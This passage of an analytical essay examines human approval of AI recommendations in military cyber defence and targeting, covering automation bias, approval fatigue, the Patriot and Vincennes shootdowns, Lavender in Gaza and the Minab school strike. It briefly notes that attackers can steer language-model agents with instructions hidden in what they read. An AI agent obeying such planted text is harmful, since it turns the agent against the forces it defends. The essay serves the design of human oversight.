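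These figures are a good reason not to wait hours for a routine patch. They are less informative about isolation, because the tracker measures how soon attackers begin to use a flaw, not how quickly they spread once inside a network. They also don't mean that the agent has to make permanent changes alone. When somebody discloses a flaw, the agent could block outside access to the vulnerable service for two hours, within its limits, while a person decides on the patch.

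There is evidence that machines can do some defensive work unaided. Ghanem cites the 2025 final of a competition in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, banned human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones nobody had known about. But a false alarm in that kind of work wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas wrongly isolating a system could stop a convoy.

The Cipher Brief article also argues that human review can lose the machine's speed if reviewers redo its work, and add delay without adding safety if they don't. This is true of an approver who sees only the agent's own summary. But the article overlooks the approver who knows one relevant fact, such as the analyst with the travel register, and can correct the agent without repeating its analysis. Where no such person exists, the article is right to recommend admitting that the decision is autonomous and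 designing the controls to match. Pre-authorised limits are one way to do that.

Opponents of wider autonomy worry most about errors made at machine speed. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write that defensive agents face harder obstacles than offensive ones. An attacking agent can be useful if it does one narrow task well, but a defending agent has to work continuously on a changing network. Many defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulators that show them the whole network, while real defenders get partial and late information. A wrong action may disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the enemy.

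Some of these obstacles apply mainly to agents trained for a network of one fixed size. Agents built on language models adapt more easily, although Dotterrer and colleagues warn that attackers can steer them with instructions hidden in the material they read. Caps and tested rollback keep the damage from wrong isolations small, but analysts still have to search for intrusions that the agent misses.

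Agents that only isolate their own side's computers carry much less risk of escalation than offensive agents. The Just Security article describes how an offensive agent's operation could spread beyond its target, or look like an attack on nuclear command systems, before either government could explain itself. It recommends executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations. The article also quotes a White House strategy from March that calls for AI agents to scale "network defense and disruption", but an agent that disrupts an opponent's systems is no longer purely defensive. Even on its own network, an agent that cut off a warning system during a crisis could lead commanders to think an attack had begun, so warning systems belong on the excluded list.

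The hardest objection to answer is that the people who set the limits may keep loosening them. Suppose a commander raises the cap from 20 to 200 in a crisis. The attack ends, nobody complains, and the cap stays at 200 until the next crisis, when somebody raises it again. Cyber conflict makes this likely because states probe one another's networks all the time, so there is no ceasefire to mark a return to normal. The usual answer is to make every loosened limit expire. That helps, but renewal has to take some effort, because otherwise a busy officer can renew a permission as easily as click "always allow".

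### Widening the limits and restoring them

A continuum that ran only from peace to war would give agents more freedom in war whether or not that helped. War increases the damage an intruder does per minute, which favours acting without approval. But it also increases the harm from a mistake, because the logistics officer the agent cuts off may be supplying troops in combat. If both harms triple in the earlier calculation, the longest acceptable wait for approval is still about twelve minutes. A surge in false alarms would favour more human review, because fewer of the agent's actions would be right.

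The trigger should therefore be something that people have confirmed on the network. The number of alarms is a poor trigger, because an opponent can generate alarms to widen the limits and then provoke the agent into disconnecting more computers. For the headquarters in the example, the rule could read:

> Only the accountable owner or a named deputy may widen these limits, and only after analysts have confirmed intrusions on at least five computers. The owner or deputy shall record the evidence, the new limits and the reason. The wider limits end after 12 hours. A more senior officer may renew them once, after speaking to a unit that has lost computers. Any analyst on shift may narrow the limits at once.

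The rule makes it easier to narrow the advance authorisation than to widen it, because narrowing it by mistake usually does less harm. The night supervisor, who feels the pressure of the queue most directly, cannot widen it. Talking to an affected unit gives the senior officer some evidence that didn't come from the agent or the security team.

Even in an emergency, the excluded systems should stay excluded and two sources of evidence should still be required, since an opponent would gain most from the removal of these limits. The owner should also choose the higher emergency cap beforehand and test it. If that cap is 40 isolations an hour, the staff should have practised reconnecting 40 computers at once.

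Raising the cap also gives the analysts more work. With 40 isolations and 25 other requests an hour, they have 65 reviews to do, and four analysts can do only 60. The colonel who doubles the cap therefore has to call in a fifth. Otherwise the backlog returns, and isolations start to expire without a review.

When the 12 hours end, software outside the agent's control should automatically restore the old limits. It should not reconnect computers just because the smaller cap applies again. If 35 computers are isolated then, each stays isolated until an analyst decides or its isolation expires, and the agent isolates no more until it is back under 20 an hour.

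If the headquarters still needs the wider limits after the renewal, the emergency conditions have become normal. The colonel should then propose new standing limits, with new rollback tests and a record of how many of the emergency isolations were wrong.

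## Why people approve wrong recommendations

The earlier calculation about the officer's account assumed that the night analyst catches half of the false alarms. Even an analyst with the right authority and a clear screen may catch far fewer, because working with a reliable machine changes what people check and how much they trust their own judgement. Experiments have measured some of these effects, and American air-defence crews have shown them in war.

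### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the analyst disables an innocent officer's account because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An approval requirement can prevent only errors of commission, since an agent that misses an intrusion sends no approval request.

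In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

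People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They switched their answer in 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds in armed forces, an officer who has just taken a short AI course may be more easily swayed than one who has taken none.

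However, the experiment counted all switches the same way, whether participants moved to a correct answer or a wrong one. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, and only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

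| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements with the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all disagreements with the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The newer study therefore confirms that people follow wrong AI advice on this task, but the cadets did so less than half as often. The gap remains in the adjusted estimate, which accounts for the cadets being much better at the task. The study is still a mild test of military judgement, since the cadets volunteered for a little course credit, finished in about twelve minutes and had no lives at stake. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

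Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It is sensible to trust a tested system more outside a laboratory, but in this experiment the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description could not help the cadets judge whether a recommendation was right. A supplier's assurances could sway an approver in the same way.

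Both experiments used prepared answers labelled as AI, so neither shows how officers respond to a language model that defends its recommendation in fluent prose. Some evidence comes from programming. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an early controlled study of AI coding assistants, in which people who had an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Today's models write better code, but the users' misplaced confidence is more worrying for approval, because a confident approver sees no reason to check the recommendation again.

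When an approver has automation bias, the record shows that they approved recommendations that contradicted evidence they had already seen. For example, an analyst reads in the travel register that an officer flew abroad on Tuesday, but still approves disabling the officer's account.

### Complacency after a long run of good results

A complacent approver doesn't open the travel register because the agent has been right for months, other work is waiting, and the approver attends to whatever seems more likely to go wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that complacency arises when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also found automation bias in experts and in teams, so a unit can't rely on experience or a second reviewer to remove either problem.

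A steady record of accuracy seems to make people more likely to approve wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely, which goes a little too far because the comparison was between constant and varying accuracy.

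It would not make sense to buy a less accurate agent to keep approvers alert. Suppose one agent is wrong once in 1,000 requests and its complacent approver catches 20% of the errors. On average, fewer than one wrong action per 1,000 requests gets through. If another agent is wrong 50 times in 1,000 requests and its alert approver catches 60% of the errors, 20 wrong actions get through. The unit should choose the first agent, but it should not assume that the approver will catch the agent's rare errors.

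A sign of complacency is that approvers stop opening the evidence even though they receive no more requests than before. An analyst who checked the travel register for nine out of ten alarms last winter might now check it for one in ten.

### Approval fatigue

Fatigue comes from the number of requests, and it can set in during the first week with a new system. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests a night and two are wrong. An analyst who reads each one carefully falls visibly behind. If the analyst instead approves them all unread, 99% of the approvals are right, and the analyst finishes on time and may not hear about the two mistakes for days.

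Neither aircraft experiment could detect this effect, because each participant made only ten decisions after the practice rounds. Figures on how often people approve AI agents' requests don't show whether it occurs either. If 99% of the requests are right, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, only slightly fewer than someone who clicks without reading.

The timing of decisions is more informative because it helps distinguish fatigue from complacency. A tired approver might spend forty seconds on each request at the start of a shift and four by the end, refuse fewer requests as the shift goes on, and recover by the next one. A complacent approver is quick from the first request. A rise in "always allow" clicks is another warning sign.

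### Loss of skill

People who no longer do a task themselves gradually lose the ability to tell whether a machine has done it well. The US Army's Patriot air-defence units, which use radar and largely automated software to shoot down missiles and aircraft, are an example. For twelve years, the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot engagements to concentrate on ballistic missiles. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it acknowledged that some of the skills these officers needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied". The Army blamed the emphasis of the training, so automation was probably not the only cause.

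Hawley (2017) worked on the Patriot missile system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley argues that operators who mostly watch a machine are slower to notice problems and slower to take over. Automation also doesn't reduce the need for expertise, contrary to common belief, because overruling a system at the right moment requires understanding both the job and how the software reaches its decisions. Simulators help less than people expect, because routine sessions don't build the skills that extreme situations demand.

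Skill loss is easy to miss while the software is running. It becomes noticeable during an outage or a drill, when analysts who used to judge a suspicious sign-in from the raw logs can no longer do so without the agent's summary.

### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people share responsibility for a check, each may do less of it. In Cymek's experiments, second inspectors checked less when they could see the first inspector's marks. An analyst may likewise treat an AI agent's analysis as a first inspection and check less, although the experiments didn't test this.

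When two people must approve an action, each may rely on the other to check it. Asking them why they said yes can reveal this. For example, the analyst may say the duty officer would have objected, while the duty officer says the analyst had looked at the logs, and neither can describe a check of their own. If the second approver has not disagreed with the first in a year, that is another reason to ask.

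### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject advice they should have taken, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This was the more common error in the West Point study. The cadets rejected about eleven correct recommendations for every wrong one they followed, compared with five for the public. The cadets had some protection against bad advice, but it did not help them accept good advice.

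Kahn and colleagues point out that participants who kept a wrong answer may have distrusted the AI or felt sure of their own answer. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that confidence matters. Participants who got every practice round right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

The eleven-to-one ratio would not carry over to a real system, because the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than any force would tolerate. An agent that is right 95% of the time gives its approver many more chances to reject good advice. In cyber defence, each such rejection may let an intruder keep copying files while the analyst questions a correct alarm.

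An approver who refused every request would stop every wrong action but make the agent useless. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe the most demanding form of oversight as "synergy", in which people correct the system's errors and trust it when it is working well, so that people and system together do better than either would alone. A unit that praises its analysts only for catching errors will probably see them refuse more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

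### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that these were two of eleven engagements by US Patriot units, and that the other nine were against ballistic missiles. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.)

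The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

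The Army had taught its crews what looks like automation bias. The inquiry noted that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley traces that culture to Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, which led to complacency across the organisation. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't include these warnings. The Army drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had set out the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

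After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody could check again before any missile was fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the missile it fired hit the F/A-18.

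The director had in effect approved the launch without knowing it. This failure differs somewhat from those described above. The safeguard depended on the director giving an order, and the director either didn't know or had forgotten what that order would do in automatic mode. An approver needs to see which mode the system is in as well as what it recommends.

The investigators blamed more than the crews. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. It also criticised Patriot's classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of reflecting the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture that might have identified the aircraft as friendly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived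 Self-Defense'* (2004) reports narrower findings from US Central Command, which attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), added that one of the friend-or-foe systems had already performed badly in many exercises and nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas the crews in Iraq faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised nine genuine alarms and 41 false ones. A crew could truthfully have been told that the software was right about 99.9% of aircraft, even though 82% of its missile alarms were wrong.

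*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines causes that precede the approval decision, in how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its examples is an earlier Patriot fault. The computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran, and no approver at a console could have made up for that. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

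An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight, because it thought there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley has the better case. The director nearly became the "moral crumple zone" that Boardman and McNeish warn about.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then went too far the other way and barred the units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

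### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

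A review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), describes how the mistakes built up. A crew member picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from a different aircraft, because the equipment was still querying the area around the airfield and did not automatically follow the airliner. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat centre questioned the F-14 label. Another crew member then said the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was in fact climbing. Three others supported this claim, and investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that view independently.

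Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation into the USS Vincennes' shooting down of an Iranian airliner, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part in the mistake, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted the data to match that expectation. If the four people who believed that the aircraft was descending had taken the idea from each other, their agreement gave the captain little more assurance than one person's report would have.

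Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the system's identification. But the chairman's review found that Aegis had collected accurate data and could not identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. The crew therefore misread a correct display, and no machine recommended firing. The case is still useful for designing approvals, because the captain relied on a summary that others had prepared and had no time to check it. An officer who approves an AI agent's request based on the agent's own summary is in a similar position.

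The chairman held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and found no culpable conduct on the ship. But the review recommended changes to the Aegis displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. It also recommended that a senior member of the watch confirm critical reports as the captain approached the point of firing. In this case, that officer would have had only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the captain's decision. The chairman doubted that the correct altitude alone would have changed the outcome.

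### What the evidence says about remedies

**Training** may reduce automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it, while Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' results as a sign that military education can reduce it. The West Point study is weak support for AI courses in particular. It compared two groups that differed in many ways, and after the researchers controlled for group, participants' AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

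The Army changed Patriot training after 2003. Trainees now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn to question the computer's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Rehearsing known failures seems to prepare people mainly for those failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organisations' efforts against automation bias can succeed, though mishaps remain possible. A unit should therefore train approvers on wrong recommendations of unfamiliar kinds, and should not count course attendance as a safeguard.

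Explanations look less promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model's explanation may also not reflect how it reached its answer. Ghanem cites tests in which eight models gave inconsistent and unfaithful judgements about flaws in code, and in which renaming things in the code changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six. Newer models are probably more consistent, but an explanation from the system that made the recommendation still doesn't independently confirm it.

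**Recording a judgement first** has better support but a clear drawback. In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice. That may be why so few followed wrong advice and so many rejected correct advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much difference the order made.

Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its effects. Suppose an analyst, like their participants, resists 80% of wrong advice but accepts only 34% of correct advice. If the analyst disagrees with an agent 100 times and the agent is right in 60 of them, the analyst wrongly refuses about 40 actions and wrongly approves eight. Someone who approved everything would have let all 40 wrong actions through. The analyst's judgement therefore prevents 32 wrong actions but causes about 40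 wrongful refusals, which is worth it if a wrong action does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Wrongly revoking a certificate that a rescue team depends on would easily do that much harm, but wrongly blocking an outside address for thirty minutes probably wouldn't.

**Varied reliability** reduced errors in the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed, but nobody should make a live defence agent less accurate on purpose. A unit can instead vary the accuracy of recommendations in training. It can also put an occasional seeded fault (a deliberately wrong recommendation) into the real queue, as long as the software can't carry it out if somebody approves it.

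## Approval under wartime pressure in Gaza and Iran

Israeli and American officials say that people, not AI, decided which targets to strike in the wars in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. That may well be true, but a person can decide in seconds, or decide carefully from a file that is ten years out of date. The evidence on how people made these decisions is uneven. Some comes from the armed forces, but much comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

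### Lavender, Gospel and twenty seconds

The Israeli military uses two AI tools that became widely known through press reports. According to IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps create profiles of fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender helps create profiles of people. Humans then analyse the profiles before any strike.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of how Israeli officers approved targets chosen by software. It is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen somebody. One officer reported spending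 about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The army allowed this despite knowing that about 10% of the markings were errors.

People often mistake these figures for measurements. The twenty seconds is one officer's description of a personal habit, not an average across the force. The 37,000 figure counts everyone the software marked, whether or not the air force attacked them. If the error rate held across the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

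What the officer checked matters more than how long it took. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when Lavender has marked a woman. Any man with no link to an armed group would pass this check, even if it lasted an hour.

The size of the list doesn't explain such short reviews either. Twenty-six people working eight-hour shifts could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished within a month. Ten minutes is not long to decide whether somebody is a fighter, but it is thirty times as long as the review the officer described. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said that a person had to verify each target "for just a few seconds" and mentioned checks that officers had made "at first". If reviewers did drop checks as they got used to the software, that would fit the complacency found in other settings.

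They were also under pressure to produce more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. Before the war, in a 2021 book, an officer whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 had already described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

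### The Israeli military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have consistently denied that AI chooses whom to attack. In 2024 they described Lavender as a database (Fortune, 2024). An IDF paper (2024) acknowledges both tools and presents them as support for intelligence analysis.

The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a film by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 Israeli intelligence officers, according to the film's website, NAZA Documentary (2026). The IDF replied that decisions on selecting and approving strikes "are made by human personnel only". i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) summarises a longer rebuttal that followed, in which the military said that analysts identify targets under set procedures and operational commanders make the final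 decisions. The military also objected that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it alleges, and cites no directives or records.

An Israeli official quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) said that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses all worked in the first. This is partly persuasive, because an intelligence officer who marks a name for other people to examine might spend twenty seconds on it without that being the whole review. But the officer in the 2024 article said the twenty seconds came directly before authorising a bombing, which contradicts the official's account on that point. The military's position also changed. On 11 September it said nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served at all, and two weeks later the official said they had all served in the first stage.

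The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that air force operations staff and military lawyers take part in decisions, and that the air force sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared. It also reports that the military acknowledges making more mistakes about nearby civilians during a hostage rescue in June 2024, because people had less time to understand the scene. The rescue was an emergency rather than a routine review of a target list, but having less time presumably leads to more mistakes in both.

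More than two years on, the tools' existence and general purpose are documented, as is the army's count of 15,000 targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The review times and the 10% error rate still come only from unnamed witnesses. The military could settle much of this, without identifying a source or a target, by publishing how many people reviewed Lavender's output in the first month, how long they took, and how often they rejected it.

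Ben Daniel, whose essay is fiercely critical of the war, objects that the law examines attacks one at a time, so each can pass without anyone examining the total harm. This objection would apply even if every review had been thorough. If a force carries out 400 strikes a day and expects each to kill two civilians, an approver might reasonably accept any one of them, but nobody has approved 800 civilian deaths a day. Requiring a senior commander to approve the number of strikes and the expected total of civilian deaths each day can close that gap.

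The officers Abraham interviewed also said that the army preferred to bomb targets at home, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there. If that is right, many civilians died in strikes on correctly identified men. A reviewer who checked identity perfectly would not have prevented those deaths, because they resulted from a policy that someone more senior had set.

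### A thousand targets in a day

Most arguments about AI and targeting now cite a figure of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, but sources differ on whether it counts targets generated or targets struck. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that period. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, also counts targets struck.

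The second version fits better with the official counts of attacks, which are 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. At those totals, the campaign started at about 500 targets a day and then slowed to roughly 320. The first version could also be true, but if both numbers referred to the same targets, the force would have struck practically everything the software proposed, and there is no public evidence for that. The safest statement is that forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and that Maven helped to produce an unknown share of them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons.

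Critics sometimes turn the figure into a review time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the whole force, not the time anybody spent on a target. If reviewers worked around the clock and each target went to one of them, the time available would be:

review time per target = reviewers on duty × 86 seconds

Central Command has not said how many reviewers it had on duty. Five would have had about seven minutes for each target, and fifty would have had 72 minutes.

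People probably reviewed many of the targets before the day of the strikes, which even that calculation doesn't take into account. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that American planners choose fixed sites in advance, from a list compiled over decades, and that reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. In 48 hours, twenty reviewers could spend nearly an hour on each of 1,000 targets.

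Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI had cut processes that took hours or days to seconds. Whether this weakened human review depends on which work the software replaced. The force lost a check if those processes had included an analyst looking at a recent photograph, but not if they consisted only of copying coordinates between databases.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

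Satellite images provide the firmest public evidence. They suggest that the school was hit during a precision strike on a neighbouring military complex, and that the strike also damaged a clinic, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported*. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site had once belonged to that complex, a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, but that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The newspaper also reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, although President Trump had at first blamed Iran.

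Explanations of the strike's cause come almost entirely from unnamed people, who agree that the information was old. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a US official and a second person who said Central Command took the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's summary of that report says nobody ever saw the analyst's note.

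Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is consistent with the story of the lost note. The alerts concerned the age of the file, which staff could see, but they apparently couldn't see the note about the school. An officer who acted on the alert and ordered a new image would not have needed the note.

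The role of AI is the most disputed part. Semafor's sources blamed people, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones already on a list. In September Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Its sources, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review, also blamed stale satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, but its headline overstates them, since AI was one cause among several. The two accounts would be compatible if planners put the base on the list years ago and Maven then moved it up the list for the first day. In that case, the planners made the original error and Maven repeated it by recommending the site.

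Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be narrowly accurate, because a program that correctly ranks a bad entry has worked as intended. But if staff could skip a warning about old data and continue, somebody chose to make the warning optional. That choice may not have been Palantir's, because the platform CNN's sources described was not necessarily Maven.

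Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His statement about human decisions is therefore better read as a description of how the system is meant to work than as evidence about Minab. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

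Somebody probably approved the strike, but they could have done so without anyone verifying that the target was accurate. In March, lawmakers asked the more useful question in a letter quoted by Military Times: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?"

### An unfinished inquiry

The Pentagon has still not publicly answered the lawmakers. It announced an independent investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

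After a notable strike, analysts normally conduct a separate review of all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, said that this review almost always starts immediately, but that nobody had ordered it by early July.

That delay matters because approvers can't improve if they never learn the results of their decisions. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. The USS Vincennes shot down an airliner because of a false assumption, with no AI involved. The officers who approved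 the first day's targets in Iran later approved thousands more, and may have done so for months without knowing which of their checks had failed.

### The hearing in September

Critics testified at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, gave O'Connor two reasons for thinking so. Operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target and confirm that it is military, so they will make mistakes. And because the software does so much of the combining of intelligence into a recommendation, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. The second reason is stronger, because extra reviewers would all read the output of the same flawed software.

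On 1 May, after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon expanded the list of companies cleared to supply advanced AI models for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it did not add evaluators or lawyers to match, and that NSPM-11 calls for AI to be reliable and controllable without naming an office to ensure it.

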